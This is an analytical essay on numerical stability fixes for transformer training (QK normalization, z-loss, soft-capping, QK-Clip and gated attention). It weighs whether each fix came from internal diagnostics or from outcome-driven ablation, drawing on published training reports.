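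The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter language model with a different weak point. Its QK normalization comes from OLMo 3 and normalizes the queries of all heads in a layer as one long vector. With 32 heads of 128 entries each, that vector has 4,096 entries and, before any gains, a length of 64. The normalization does not fix how this length is divided among the heads. If all of it were in one head for both queries and keys, that head's logits could reach 64 · 64/√128 ≈ 362, which is 32 times the limit when each head is normalized separately.

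Something similar happened when the team trained with Muon. Attention logits kept growing, a few heads had far larger queries and keys than the rest, and the gradient norm eventually spiked. The team compared AdamW with Muon, then tried Muon with each head normalized separately, which kept the logits bounded. They attribute the instability to combining Muon, which couples the updates of different heads, with a normalization that controls only their total.

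The practical value of this diagnosis is less clear. The team kept the layer-wise version in its main experiments for a fair comparison with OLMo 3, and still trained on 5.73 trillion tokens and reached a lower loss than OLMo 3. Engineers guided only by outcomes might have had no reason to change anything. They could also have found the better version without a diagnosis, since an ablation sweep can easily include both layer-wise and head-wise normalization. The Kumo Tabular case is stronger evidence for inspection, because there the measurements led to a change in the released model and the problem barely showed in the loss.

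### Symptom or cause

One objection to QK normalization is that it suppresses large logits without addressing why they grow. Hajra (2026), in *Dense Local Dependencies Induce Attention-Logit Explosion and Training Instability*, makes this case for long texts. Predicting the next word often requires information from many nearby words. The attention weights then form a table, with one row per token, that has a dense band along its diagonal, and the number of independent rows grows with the length of the text. The table of logits is a product of queries and keys with d entries each, so it has at most d independent rows. The softmax can still turn these logits into an approximation of the band, but Hajra proposes that this requires larger logits as the text gets longer.

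The experiments mostly fit this account. On an artificial task, the logits needed for a given accuracy rose quickly with sequence length and fell when Hajra doubled d. The language model GPT-2 Small, with d = 64 and 16-bit arithmetic, trained stably on sequences of 512 tokens but diverged at about 2,000 and 8,000. At 2,000 tokens, either raising d to 256 or using 32-bit arithmetic prevented the divergence. The latter result suggests that large logits destabilize training largely through rounding errors. Replacing one of the twelve heads in each layer with a local head, which attends only to nearby tokens, kept training stable at 32,000 tokens for the 20,000 steps that Hajra tested.

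QK normalization also stabilized the model, unlike z-loss. But after 25,000 steps the model's loss was 3.16, compared with 2.77 for the model with local heads. Hajra takes this large gap as evidence that treating the cause is better than treating the symptom.

The comparison probably overstates the drawbacks of QK normalization. Local heads may suit text for reasons unrelated to stability, in which case they would lower the loss even in a model that was already stable. Hajra also describes a single learning-rate schedule for all the models, whereas the benefit in Djolonga and colleagues' work seems to have come from being able to use a higher rate. Hajra's explanation also cannot cover every case. Djolonga and colleagues' image model processed only 256 tokens at a time with heads of 128 entries, so the mismatch Hajra describes would have been slight, yet the model's logits passed 50,000.

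Even if the objection is right, QK normalization still counts as a fix. The objection casts doubt on how much the 2023 diagnosis explained. Researchers could choose a remedy once they saw that logits were enormous, but an explanation of why logits grow in long texts came almost four years later. By then engineers already had the remedy this explanation supports, which is to mix local and full attention. Hajra tested two such designs, inspired by papers from 2019 and 2020, and both were far more stable than standard attention. The original designs were meant to learn from less data or handle long texts with less computation, so this is another stabilizer invented for a different purpose.

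### How much depended on diagnostics

QK normalization would almost certainly have been invented around 2020 without any internal diagnostics. Henry and colleagues had a theoretical argument for it, similar earlier normalization changes to build on, and translation scores to judge the result. The main uncertainty is whether someone looked at heatmaps of the standard model first, but even then the scores would have been enough reason to keep the change.

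Diagnostics led researchers to recognize that query-key normalization prevents divergence. Liu and colleagues looked at attention maps, and Djolonga and colleagues at attention logits. With outcomes only, recognition would probably have come between a few months and two years later. It could have taken only months because the 8-billion-parameter model failed quickly and trials were affordable. It could have taken as long as two years because lowering the learning rate kept runs going, and nothing in the published method suggested that it prevents divergence. Judging by Marin's experience, access to the gradient norm might not have shortened the delay much. With ordinary telemetry, the delay would have been close to zero. The Google team needed to see that the logits were huge, but didn't need to know what any particular head was doing or why the growth began.

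Most later teams seem to have adopted QK normalization by following published examples. By 2025 OLMo, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 all used it, and Marin switched because of such reports, without measuring its own attention logits. Diagnostics influenced these teams indirectly, since Google's published case for the fix rested on attention logits. Without that case, adoption would probably have been delayed about as long as recognition of the method as a stability fix, unless a team with loss spikes had tried the 2020 method because it was easy to add.

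## Z-loss: an old penalty selected by ablation

Google researchers recognized query-key normalization as a stability fix after looking at attention logits. In the best-documented case for z-loss, another Google team recognized it as a stability fix by comparing the outcomes of a set of training runs. Its inventors had introduced the penalty eight years earlier to speed up translation.

### The penalty and its gradient

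The output z-loss adds c(log Z)² to the ordinary loss for each token, where Z is the normalizer of the output softmax and c is a coefficient, usually 0.0001. The penalty grows as Z moves away from 1 in either direction.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and gives them output logits of 1, 2 and 0. As in the earlier attention example, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. If the second token is correct, the ordinary loss is −log 0.665 = 0.41. Now suppose all three logits drift down by 20 during training.

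| Output logits | Ordinary loss | log Z | Z-loss | Gradient of the z-loss for each logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 0.0006 | 0.00012, 0.00032, 0.00004 |
| −19, −18, −20 | 0.41 | −17.59 | 0.031 | −0.00086, −0.00234, −0.00032 |

The z-loss gradient with respect to logit j is 2c · log Z · pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of token j. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so the z-loss lowers all three logits slightly in the first row and raises them in the second. The shift doesn't change the ordinary loss, whose gradients are 0.245, −0.335 and 0.090 in both rows and sum to zero.

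Because the push is proportional to pⱼ, it acts mostly on likely tokens. If one unlikely token's logit falls to −1,000 while the others stay near zero, Z hardly changes and the penalty has no effect. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) point out in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* that z-loss restrains a single very high logit much more than a single very low one.

The router z-loss applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models. These replace some layers with several parallel networks, called experts, and a small router decides which experts process each token. The router computes one logit per expert and applies a softmax. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, penalized these logits with

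router z-loss = (1/B) Σᵢ (log Σⱼ exp(xᵢⱼ))²

where B is the number of tokens in the batch and xᵢⱼ is the router's logit for token i and expert j. They multiplied it by 0.001 before adding it to the loss.

### From faster translation to stable training

The penalty seems to have first appeared in machine translation. In *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014) trained a network to score candidate words for a translation system. To turn one word's logit into a probability, the system had to compute the logits of all 32,000 vocabulary words and sum their exponentials to get Z. If log Z were always 0, the word's own logit would already be its log-probability, and the system wouldn't need to compute the others. They therefore added α(log Z)² to the training loss and used the raw logit when translating, which made lookups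 about 15 times faster.

They compared four values of α. Without the penalty, log Z was on average 5.02 away from zero. With α = 0.1, the distance fell to 0.68, and the average log-probability of the correct word barely changed, from −1.82 to −1.83. With α = 1, the distance fell to 0.28, but the log-probability dropped to −1.91. They chose 0.1, a thousand times the coefficient now common in language models.

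The distance of log Z from zero is a measurement of the network's output layer. It was also the error in the scores that the translation system would use, and the team wasn't using it to diagnose a failure. The network did have a stability problem, which the team dealt with separately by limiting how far each weight could move in one step. Nothing in the paper connects the penalty with stability.

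Zoph and colleagues trace their router penalty to the code of Mesh TensorFlow, a 2018 Google library for splitting large models across processors, which applied z-loss to the output logits. The comments in T5X (2023), a later Google library, list two uses for the penalty. It encourages the logits to be normalized log-probabilities, which was Devlin and colleagues' aim. It also keeps the logits from drifting so far from zero that rounding errors become unacceptable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The second use addresses a numerical problem in training, but a comment in a 2023 release can't show why someone added the penalty years earlier.

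PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022, used the penalty with c = 0.0001 to keep training stable. Later papers often treat PaLM as the origin of z-loss. Wortsman and colleagues credit its developers with proposing z-loss as a remedy, and Stollenwerk and colleagues credit them with introducing it. A reader relying on these credits would conclude that z-loss was a stability fix from the start. It's unclear whether PaLM's developers had seen output logits drift in a failing run or had taken the setting from Google's existing code.

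### Six changes, all stable

Of all the researchers who found these fixes, Zoph and colleagues came closest to a blind search. They first needed a model that failed often but took little enough compute to train repeatedly. Small models rarely diverged, and large unstable ones took too much compute. They chose a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts in every fourth feed-forward layer and about as much computation per token as T5-XL, an earlier Google language model. They trained it on multilingual text, which made failures more common, and about a third of the runs were unstable.

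The team trained the unmodified model with six random seeds and each of six modified versions with three, for 20,000 steps per run. They recorded how many runs were stable and the average quality, measured as negative loss on English text (higher is better).

| Version | Stable runs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4 of 6 | −1.755 |
| Router z-loss | 3 of 3 | −1.741 |
| Random noise of up to 1% on the router's input | 3 of 3 | −1.777 |
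| Dropout (randomly zeroing activations) | 3 of 3 | −1.822 |
| Plain feed-forward layers in place of gated ones | 3 of 3 | −1.849 |
| No learned scale in the normalization layers | 3 of 3 | −2.020 |
| Tight limit on the size of optimizer updates | 3 of 3 | −4.206 |

All six candidates were stable in every run, so the team chose between them by quality. Three stable runs are also weak evidence that any one of them works, because a change with no effect would produce that result about 30% of the time. The limit on updates severely reduced quality, equivalent to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 67 instead of 5.8, and looser limits didn't reliably stabilize training. The router z-loss was the only change that did not lower quality. Its small lead over the unmodified model is within the variation between seeds, so it isn't evidence of an improvement. The team also chose the coefficient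 of 0.001 by comparing the quality of trained models.

The selection was therefore blind, but Zoph and colleagues chose the candidates based on hypotheses. They removed gated layers and learned scales because they suspected that operations that multiply activations together caused instability. They tried noise partly because fine-tuning, which uses dropout, had rarely been unstable. They tried limits on updates and router logits because such constraints had worked well in other networks.

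### Rounding as a motive and as an explanation

Zoph and colleagues attribute the success of the router z-loss to smaller rounding errors. The gap between neighboring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size, from about 0.016 between 2 and 4 to 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. In their example, a softmax receives ten logits of 128 and one of 128.5. The largest should get a weight of 0.142, but bfloat16 rounds 128.5 down to 128, so it gets 0.091 like the others, an error of 36%. The model multiplies the chosen expert's output by this weight, and rounding can also change whether a token goes to a second expert. Logits of 0 and 0.5 would give the same correct weights, and bfloat16 can represent both exactly. The z-loss pushes logits strongly toward such small values. With a coefficient of 0.001, it would add about 17 to the loss for the token in the example.

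The team preferred a penalty to clipping for the same reason. Clipping replaces any logit beyond a limit with the limit itself. It happens after rounding, so it can't undo the rounding error, and it can introduce a larger error of its own. With a limit of 100, for example, logits of 110 and 150 would become equal. A penalty trains the network to produce small logits in the first place.

This reasoning probably put the router z-loss on the list of candidates. Noam Shazeer co-authored both Mesh TensorFlow and the 2022 study, and an earlier Google model had already computed its router's softmax in 32-bit precision. But the researchers chose the z-loss by comparing quality, and their main evidence for the rounding explanation is arithmetic, not a comparison of router logits in failing and healthy runs. The argument also requires no measurements, so it's compatible with blind search.

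The account is also incomplete. The router in the study already computed its softmax in 32-bit precision, where neighboring numbers are 0.125 apart only at values of about a million. Either the logits were enormous or the harmful rounding happened earlier, in the 16-bit operations that produce them. Measuring the logits before a crash could have helped show which, but the team didn't need to know this to choose a fix.

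Focusing on exponentials also brought Zoph and colleagues close to the problem that Google's image researchers diagnosed a year later. They had noticed that encoder-decoder models, which have extra attention layers, failed more often than decoder-only models with the same amount of computation, and that deeper models failed more often than shallower ones. In both cases the less stable design has more attention layers and so more exponentials. In a footnote, they report that a z-loss on the attention logits also improved stability without lowering quality, and they suggest trying it in models without experts. They had inferred from outcomes alone that attention might be a weak point, and they had a working remedy. This makes the shorter end of the estimated delay for query-key normalization, a matter of months, more plausible.

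### A benefit that a small ablation missed

Most teams already use weight decay, which partly substitutes for the output z-loss. It shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step, which indirectly restrains the output logits. Wortsman and colleagues found that without weight decay, output logits diverged at high learning rates in models of every size they tested, and that z-loss prevented this. Weight decay also reduced the problem in their larger models. A blind search on a model with ordinary weight decay might therefore find no benefit from z-loss and drop it.

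Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* shows how this can happen. The team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 42 billion tokens with and without z-loss, under two learning-rate schedules with different amounts of weight decay. Z-loss had no visible effect on the loss or on benchmarks. To the team's surprise, however, the output matrix, which converts the model's final vector into logits, became larger with z-loss, while the learned scale of the normalization layer just before it became smaller. Their explanation is that the penalty acts on the combined effect of the two, and the scale had no weight decay to restrain it.

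Yet Marin had needed z-loss in its 8-billion-parameter run. The team left it out at first because training was stable and they wanted a simple recipe. After 4.8 trillion tokens, they tried lowering the learning rate from 0.00017 to 0.000017 in a side experiment, and the training loss slowly rose. Resetting the optimizer's statistics did not help, and neither did removing weight decay, which was probably the wrong change given Wortsman and colleagues' results. A second attempt, with a higher final learning rate and a different data mix, had the same problem.

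The team then repeated the run while logging norms throughout the network, and saw the output matrix growing out of control. According to Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the matrix's gradient had exploded well before the loss began to rise. A z-loss with c = 0.0001 fixed the problem. The team used it for the last 1.34 trillion tokens of training and made it the default for later runs.

Measurements inside the network led directly to the fix, after several attempts guided by the loss had failed. But by 2025 z-loss was a standard stability measure, and the team could test it with a short run. Without the logging, finding it would probably have taken days or weeks longer. The 1.4-billion-parameter ablation would have given the team no reason to use z-loss, because its settings never caused the failure that z-loss prevents.

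### Copying the penalty and improving on it

An ablation on a newer model gave a clearer result for the router version. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained mixture-of-experts models with and without the penalty. The version with it had fewer loss spikes, a lower loss and better benchmark results, and the team accepted a 2% reduction in training speed. They copied the coefficient of 0.001 without testing others. They said they used the penalty because large logits could cause numeric overflow, whereas Zoph and colleagues had worried about rounding. Overflow seems less likely, since bfloat16 can hold numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. But the penalty would have done better in the ablation whichever explanation the team believed.

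The output version has also spread widely. In 2026, Stollenwerk and colleagues still describe it as the most common remedy for diverging output logits, and they list Meta's Chameleon and recent OLMo models among those trained with it. Some developers have chosen related methods instead. Baichuan 2 penalizes the square of the largest logit, and Gemma 2 uses soft-capping. One reason to keep z-loss is that it's a low-risk precaution. Experiments on GPT-2 models in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) suggest that a small coefficient can leave a model's quality intact, while large ones bring trade-offs that depend on the model.

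Stollenwerk and colleagues object that z-loss treats a symptom. Each token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and the token's output embedding, a learned vector. If all the embeddings shift in the same direction, the average logit shifts with them. Earlier work traced this common shift to the way the Adam optimizer scales its steps. Their remedy, centering, subtracts the average embedding from every embedding after each step. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and sets the average logit to zero.

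They compared the remedies in models with 16 to 221 million parameters, without weight decay, at seven learning rates. Their main measure was learning-rate sensitivity, the average increase in loss relative to the best learning rate. For the largest model, sensitivity was 0.412 with no remedy, 0.109 with z-loss and 0.061 with centering. Some z-loss runs diverged at high learning rates, but no centering runs did. Centering added less than 1% to training time at every model size, compared with up to 6.4% for z-loss.

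Studying the mechanism did produce an improvement, but its practical value may be small. All three versions of the largest model reached the same loss, 3.05, at the best learning rate. Soft-capping, which also does not address the cause, had a sensitivity of 0.073, so engineers could have gotten most of the improvement over z-loss without the diagnosis. The advantage might shrink further in models with ordinary weight decay.

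### What diagnostics added

The invention of the penalty owed nothing to diagnostics. Devlin and colleagues wanted fast lookups and judged the result by speed and accuracy.

Zoph and colleagues selected the router version by counting stable runs and comparing quality, so having only outcome data would not have delayed its recognition. The record for the output version is thinner. If someone at Google tried the penalty after noticing drifting logits, recognition might have come up to a year or so later without that observation. A longer delay is unlikely, because the penalty was already in Google's code and the router study gave engineers a reason to try it elsewhere. With ordinary telemetry, the delay would have been close to zero, since log Z is a single number that the program already computes.

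Teams mostly adopted z-loss by following published examples, including their coefficients. Marin was the exception, and inspection probably saved that team a few weeks at most. Marin's case also shows a limit of blind search. Zoph and colleagues could select the penalty by comparing outcomes because they had built a test in which a third of the runs failed, whereas Marin's problem appeared only at a very low learning rate, after trillions of tokens.

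## Logit soft-capping and QK-Clip: a borrowed bound and a fix that needs a measurement

Z-loss penalizes extreme logits, while logit soft-capping and QK-Clip limit them. Soft-capping uses a fixed formula inside the network that goes back to a 2016 paper on route planning. QK-Clip shrinks a head's query and key weights whenever the head's largest attention logit passes a threshold, so the training program must measure that logit.

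### The formula and its fading gradient

Soft-capping replaces each logit with

c · tanh(logit/c)

where c is the cap. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so small logits hardly change and no logit can pass c in either direction. The slope of the formula is 1 − tanh²(logit/c). With a cap of 50:

| Raw logit | Capped logit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.0 | 0.86 |
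| 200 | 49.97 | 0.0013 |

The slope scales the gradient that reaches the queries and keys, so that gradient is about 640 times weaker for a raw logit of 200 than for one of 20. This removes most of the gradient that would push the larger logit higher, but also most of the gradient that would bring it down.

A cap of 50 is also fairly loose. If one logit is 50 and the rest are zero, the softmax still puts almost all the weight on that token. By comparison, query-key (QK) normalization without learned gains limits logits to about 11.3 when the head dimension is 128. The cap has more effect when several logits are very large. Raw logits of 150 and 200 become 49.75 and 49.97, which gives the two tokens similar weights.

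### From route planning to Gemma

In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Bello, Pham and colleagues trained a network by rewarding it for finding short tours through a set of cities. The network chose one city at a time by sampling from a softmax, and they used tanh to keep the logits between −10 and 10. A network that becomes certain of its choices too early stops trying alternatives. They found that the bound helped with exploration and brought "marginal performance gains", but they did not present it as a cure for failing runs.

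Their formula, 10 · tanh(logit), also lacked the division inside the tanh, so it multiplied small logits by about ten. The later version leaves small logits almost unchanged.

*Gemma 2* (2024), a report on Google's open language models, describes the later version. The team capped attention logits at 50 and output logits at 30, and cited Bello and colleagues. The report gives no reason for the caps, and its ablations cover several other choices, such as network depth and the number of key heads, but not capping. No one has published an account of how the team arrived at the caps, so it's unclear whether someone at Google watched logits grow and looked for a bound, or tried the formula and liked the results. Other Google researchers had described exploding attention logits in 2023, so the diagnosis was available.

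Gemma 3 replaced soft-capping with QK normalization. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) cites Google's 22-billion-parameter image model, the study by Wortsman and colleagues, and Meta's Chameleon as inspiration, but does not compare the two methods. Gemma 4 keeps QK normalization, which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) credits to Henry and colleagues.

### A comparison of ten configurations

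Between the releases of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues at NVIDIA compared soft-capping with its alternatives in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (2024). They trained an 830-million-parameter language model and raised the learning rate until it diverged, as Wortsman and colleagues had done. The unmodified model was stable at a learning rate of 0.006 and diverged at 0.008.

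They first compared these two runs by measuring the size of every linear layer's output. The outputs of three layers grew most in the diverging run: the layer that computes queries, keys and values; the layer that combines the outputs of the attention heads; and the last layer of the feed-forward block. They then trained ten configurations at six learning rates each.

| Highest stable learning rate tested | Configurations |
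|---|---|
| 0.006 | Unmodified model |
| 0.008 | Attention logits halved; attention weights stretched slightly and clipped to between 0 and 1 |
| 0.02 | The weight reparameterization of Zhai and colleagues; LayerScale, a learned scaling of each block's output |
| 0.04 | Soft-capping at 50; QK normalization; QK normalization plus normalized outputs in the other two fast-growing layers |
| 0.06 | QK normalization with soft-capping; normalization moved from before the query-key-value layer to after it |

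Each configuration had one run per learning rate, all from the same random seed, so a difference of one row is weak evidence. The top two rates are also close together. The team reports that the best methods allow a learning rate 1.5 times higher than QK normalization alone. This figure is the ratio of 0.06 to 0.04, and the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to 2.

The internal measurements showed which quantities grew during a failure, but not which of them caused it. Normalizing two additional layers, as the measurements suggested, did not raise the highest stable learning rate. Rybakov and colleagues concluded from the outcomes of the runs that the queries and keys were the main source of divergence and that the growth elsewhere mattered less.

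Soft-capping and QK normalization also produced different outcomes. The team trained the most stable configurations on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate. Perplexity (lower is better) was 11.19 for the unmodified model, 11.24 with soft-capping and 10.84 with QK normalization, with a margin of error of 0.1. An engineer who saw only these numbers would have had good reason to switch from soft-capping to QK normalization, as the Gemma team did.

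### Kimi K2 and logits above 1,000

QK-Clip comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trained a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), says the team chose the Muon optimizer because models trained with it learn more from the same amount of text than models trained with AdamW. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. The team writes that logits this large usually cause loss spikes and occasionally divergence. It doesn't report that the trial failed, and it seems to have treated the large logits themselves as the problem to solve.

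The blog post *QK-Clip*, by the method's author, gives a fuller account. In an earlier 16-billion-parameter model, the largest logit had risen to 120 and then fallen without intervention. In models with more than 100 billion parameters, it kept rising. The team lowered the learning rate for queries and keys, which did not work. Stronger weight decay would have reduced performance too much.

The team also rejected the two established fixes. It objected to soft-capping because the dot products that go into the cap can keep growing, and the author says the team's tests confirmed this. With a raw logit of 1,000 and a cap of 50, the slope of the capping function is about 10⁻¹⁷, so the gradient from the loss does almost nothing to reverse the growth. But neither account describes a run that failed with soft-capping, and the largest Gemma 2 model had trained on 13 trillion tokens with it. A team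 that saw only outcomes would have had less reason to rule out soft-capping.

The objection to QK normalization was that there seemed to be nothing to normalize in models that use multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design. While generating text, these models store one short compressed vector for each earlier token, instead of every head's key as a standard model does, and they never reconstruct the full keys. The team tried normalizing the parts of the queries and keys that remain available. This controlled the logits, but the model did poorly on long texts.

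After these failures, the author realized that the largest logit could itself trigger the correction.

### One clipping step

QK-Clip runs after every optimizer step, separately for each attention head.

1. While computing the loss, the program records S, the head's largest attention logit in the batch.
2. The optimizer updates the weights as usual.
3. If S is above the threshold τ, the program computes γ = τ/S and multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

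Suppose the threshold τ is 100 and a head's largest logit is 144. Then γ = 100/144 ≈ 0.694 and √γ ≈ 0.833, so each query and key becomes about 17% shorter and every logit in the head shrinks by about 31%. A logit of 144 becomes 100, and one of 142 becomes 98.6. The token with the larger logit used to get 7.4 times the weight of the other, and now gets 4 times the weight. The program measured the logit of 144 before the optimizer's update, so the new maximum can be slightly above or below 100.

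QK-Clip needs one adjustment for latent attention, where all heads share the part of each key that encodes the token's position. Shrinking that part would affect every head, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

The first version of QK-Clip clipped all the heads in a layer together. When the team monitored heads individually, it found that only a few had exploding logits and that the rest were being shrunk unnecessarily. Suppose one head's logits grow by 1% per step and clipping cancels this by shrinking the whole layer's logits by 1%. After 500 steps, a head whose logits weren't growing on their own would have logits less than 1% of their original size. Clipping each head separately fixed this problem, which would have been hard to identify from the loss.

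In the full run, with a threshold of 100, 12.7% of the heads (about 500 of the 3,904 in 61 layers of 64) needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps. Every head's largest logit then fell below 100, and clipping stopped for the remaining 150,000 steps or so. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

This evidence is limited because the team had no full-size run without clipping for comparison. They did run a controlled comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model with a threshold of 30, but the loss was nearly the same with and without clipping. This shows that clipping is harmless at that size, but it doesn't show that clipping prevents failures.

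Other groups provided the evidence on failures. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) compares two runs of GPT-2 Small that differ only in a cap on the query and key weights. Without the cap, the loss began to rise slowly at step 80,000 and the run crashed at step 104,000. The capped run was stable through step 120,000. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) tests QK-Clip itself on attention that collapses under low-precision arithmetic. None of the four runs with a clipping threshold of 30 collapsed, and their validation losses were within 0.01 of those of runs with QK normalization.

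### Reading the logit as part of the method

An engineer can add soft-capping to a model, compare the loss, and keep it without measuring the logits. Bello and colleagues' work shows that someone can also invent it without measuring them. QK-Clip needs the largest logit to determine when to shrink the query and key weights and by how much. The nearest blind equivalent is to shrink all query and key weights, or slow their updates, by a fixed amount, which is roughly what Moonshot had already tried with learning rates.

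When it runs, QK-Clip is no more diagnostic than Adam, which also uses internal quantities (its running averages of squared gradients) without anyone looking at them. But the team had to look at the logits to develop QK-Clip. They found the problem by tracking the largest logit, which also became the trigger, and they found the flaw in the first version by tracking individual heads.

But the team did not need to know why the logits grew. *Kimi K2* offers only the hypothesis that Muon changes a weight matrix equally in all directions and so is more likely than Adam to reinforce directions that are already strong. Logits depend on the product of two such matrices, which compounds the growth. QK-Clip would work the same way if this explanation were wrong.

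### Substitutes that need less measurement

Two later methods suggest that engineers can often get the same benefit as QK-Clip without a measurement, so QK-Clip's dependence on one may matter little.

*QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that QK normalization is compatible with latent attention after all. The model can fold the normalization's learned gains into the query. When it first processes a token, it can compute the divisor, a single number per key, and store it next to the compressed vector. Later it takes the dot product in compressed form and divides it by the stored divisor. If the dot product is 30 and the divisor is 1.5, the logit is 20, the same as if the model had built and normalized the full key. In a test on one layer of realistic size, the stored divisors increased memory use by 2.8% and slowed generation by less than 2%.

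The method also did better than QK-Clip when they trained 400-million-parameter models with Muon on 100 billion tokens. QK normalization gave a lower loss throughout and an average benchmark accuracy of 46.33%, compared with 44.75% for QK-Clip. At a deliberately excessive learning rate, the clipped run diverged at step 884 while the normalized one kept improving. The advantage may not carry over to larger models. The benchmarks also consist mostly of short questions, so they may miss the kind of failure on long texts that Moonshot saw with partial normalization.

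Even so, algebra could remove the obstacle that had led Moonshot to reject QK normalization. Deriving the solution didn't require looking inside a trained network. Han and colleagues plotted the largest logits mainly to check that the method worked as intended.

The other substitute adjusts learning rates. A logit is the product of a query and a key, so a small change to the query matrix changes the logits in proportion to the size of the keys, and vice versa. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) therefore sets the learning rate for the query weights in inverse proportion to the size of the key weights, and the learning rate for the key weights in inverse proportion to the size of the query weights. If a head's key matrix doubles in size, the learning rate for its query matrix halves.

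They tested this on models with about a billion parameters. With latent attention, it gave a lower loss than QK-Clip, which became unstable at the highest learning rate. With standard attention, it did slightly worse than QK normalization but trained about 10% faster. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, or about a billion tokens.

This method still requires measuring the size of the weights, so it isn't blind by the strict standard. But it needs no special attention code, and weight sizes are much easier to obtain than the largest logit. Anson and Aitchison also tested fixed, lower learning rates for queries and keys, which require no measurement. Training was stable, but the loss was higher. Moonshot's similar attempt failed, perhaps because its models were over a hundred times larger and slow growth has more time to build up in a long run.

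The substitutes weaken the case that QK-Clip was indispensable, but they appeared about four and eleven months after the Kimi K2 report, and both papers cite the report and use QK-Clip as a baseline. So they are poor evidence of what would have happened without QK-Clip. It may have sped up their development by publicizing the problem, or slowed it by making another solution less urgent.

### Verdicts on the two fixes

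Soft-capping's invention did not depend on diagnostics. It is harder to judge whether its recognition as a stability fix did, because Google published no account of it. If the Gemma 2 team chose soft-capping in response to the exploding logits that Google had found in 2023, then without diagnostics its recognition would have been delayed by a few months to two years, about as long as that of QK normalization. If the team simply tried it, there would have been no delay. The comparison by Rybakov and colleagues shows that outcomes are enough to recognize the benefit, provided soft-capping is already a candidate. The Gemma team could have adopted it, and later switched to QK normalization, on the basis of published work and ordinary loss comparisons.

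QK-Clip would not have been invented in its present form without internal measurements. Later groups would not need those measurements to show that it prevents collapse, since they could compare runs with and without it. Moonshot, however, adopted QK-Clip because of its logit measurements, before anyone had published such a comparison.

If Moonshot had tracked only outcomes, it would probably have learned of the problem from a failing run. The team might have noticed a rising gradient norm first, but that would not have shown them that the problem was in attention. In the uncapped GPT-2 run, the gradient norm began rising at about step 56,000, some 24,000 steps before the loss did. The team could then have returned to AdamW, tried soft-capping, or used standard attention with QK normalization, with some loss of training efficiency or greater memory use. A solution that kept both Muon and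 latent attention would probably have taken a few months longer, and perhaps up to a year. If the team had been monitoring the largest logit of each head, there would have been almost no delay.

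## Gated attention: reached once by diagnosis and once by sweep

In June 2023, researchers at Qualcomm derived gated attention for language models from a study of what individual attention heads do. In May 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team arrived at nearly the same gate by training some 30 variants of a model and comparing the results. Only the Qwen team tested whether the gate keeps training stable.

### Where the gate sits

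A gated head computes its output as usual and then multiplies it by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output = σ(xW) ⊙ (weighted average of the values)

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the attention layer, W is a learned matrix, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An output matrix then combines the heads, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream, the vector for each token that is updated throughout the network. A headwise gate uses one number for a whole head, while an elementwise gate uses a separate number for every entry.

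In the earlier example, the head at "slept" had the output (0.335, 0.755). A headwise gate of 0.1 would shrink this to (0.034, 0.076), and an elementwise gate of (0.9, 0.1) would give (0.302, 0.076). Neither gate changes the attention weights, as Raschka points out in *gated attention*, so gating, unlike query-key (QK) normalization, soft-capping and QK-Clip, does not limit attention logits.

### From outliers to a gate

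In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort wanted to make trained transformers more efficient to run by quantizing them, which means converting their weights and activations to 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer has only 256 levels. If these are evenly spaced from 0 to 735, neighboring levels are almost 3 apart, and small activations all round to the same few values. Trained transformers often have a few activations as large as 735. The three researchers had already published work on these outliers in 2021, so the measurements came before the fix.

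The researchers began with BERT, a 109-million-parameter language model, and recorded every activation more than six standard deviations from the mean in two late layers. More than 97% of these outliers occurred at separator tokens, periods and commas, and only a few entries of the vectors contained them. The entry with the most outliers belonged to the third attention head, so the researchers plotted that head's weights and values. The head put almost all its weight on separators and punctuation, whose values were close to zero, so its output was also close to zero and barely changed the residual stream. An image-recognition transformer had a similar pattern, with background patches instead of punctuation.

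Kevin Clark and colleagues had already interpreted attention to separators as a way for a head to do nothing, in a 2019 study of BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues added an explanation of how this produces outliers:

1. For some tokens, a head has nothing useful to add. Its attention weights must still sum to 1, so it can only approach a zero output by putting nearly all its weight on tokens with tiny values.
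2. The remaining weights must then be close to zero, which requires a large gap between logits.
3. A normalization layer rescales the vectors on their way to the attention layer. To produce a large gap despite this, the preceding feed-forward layer has to output very large numbers.
4. A softmax weight never reaches exactly zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the gap and the outliers higher as training continues.

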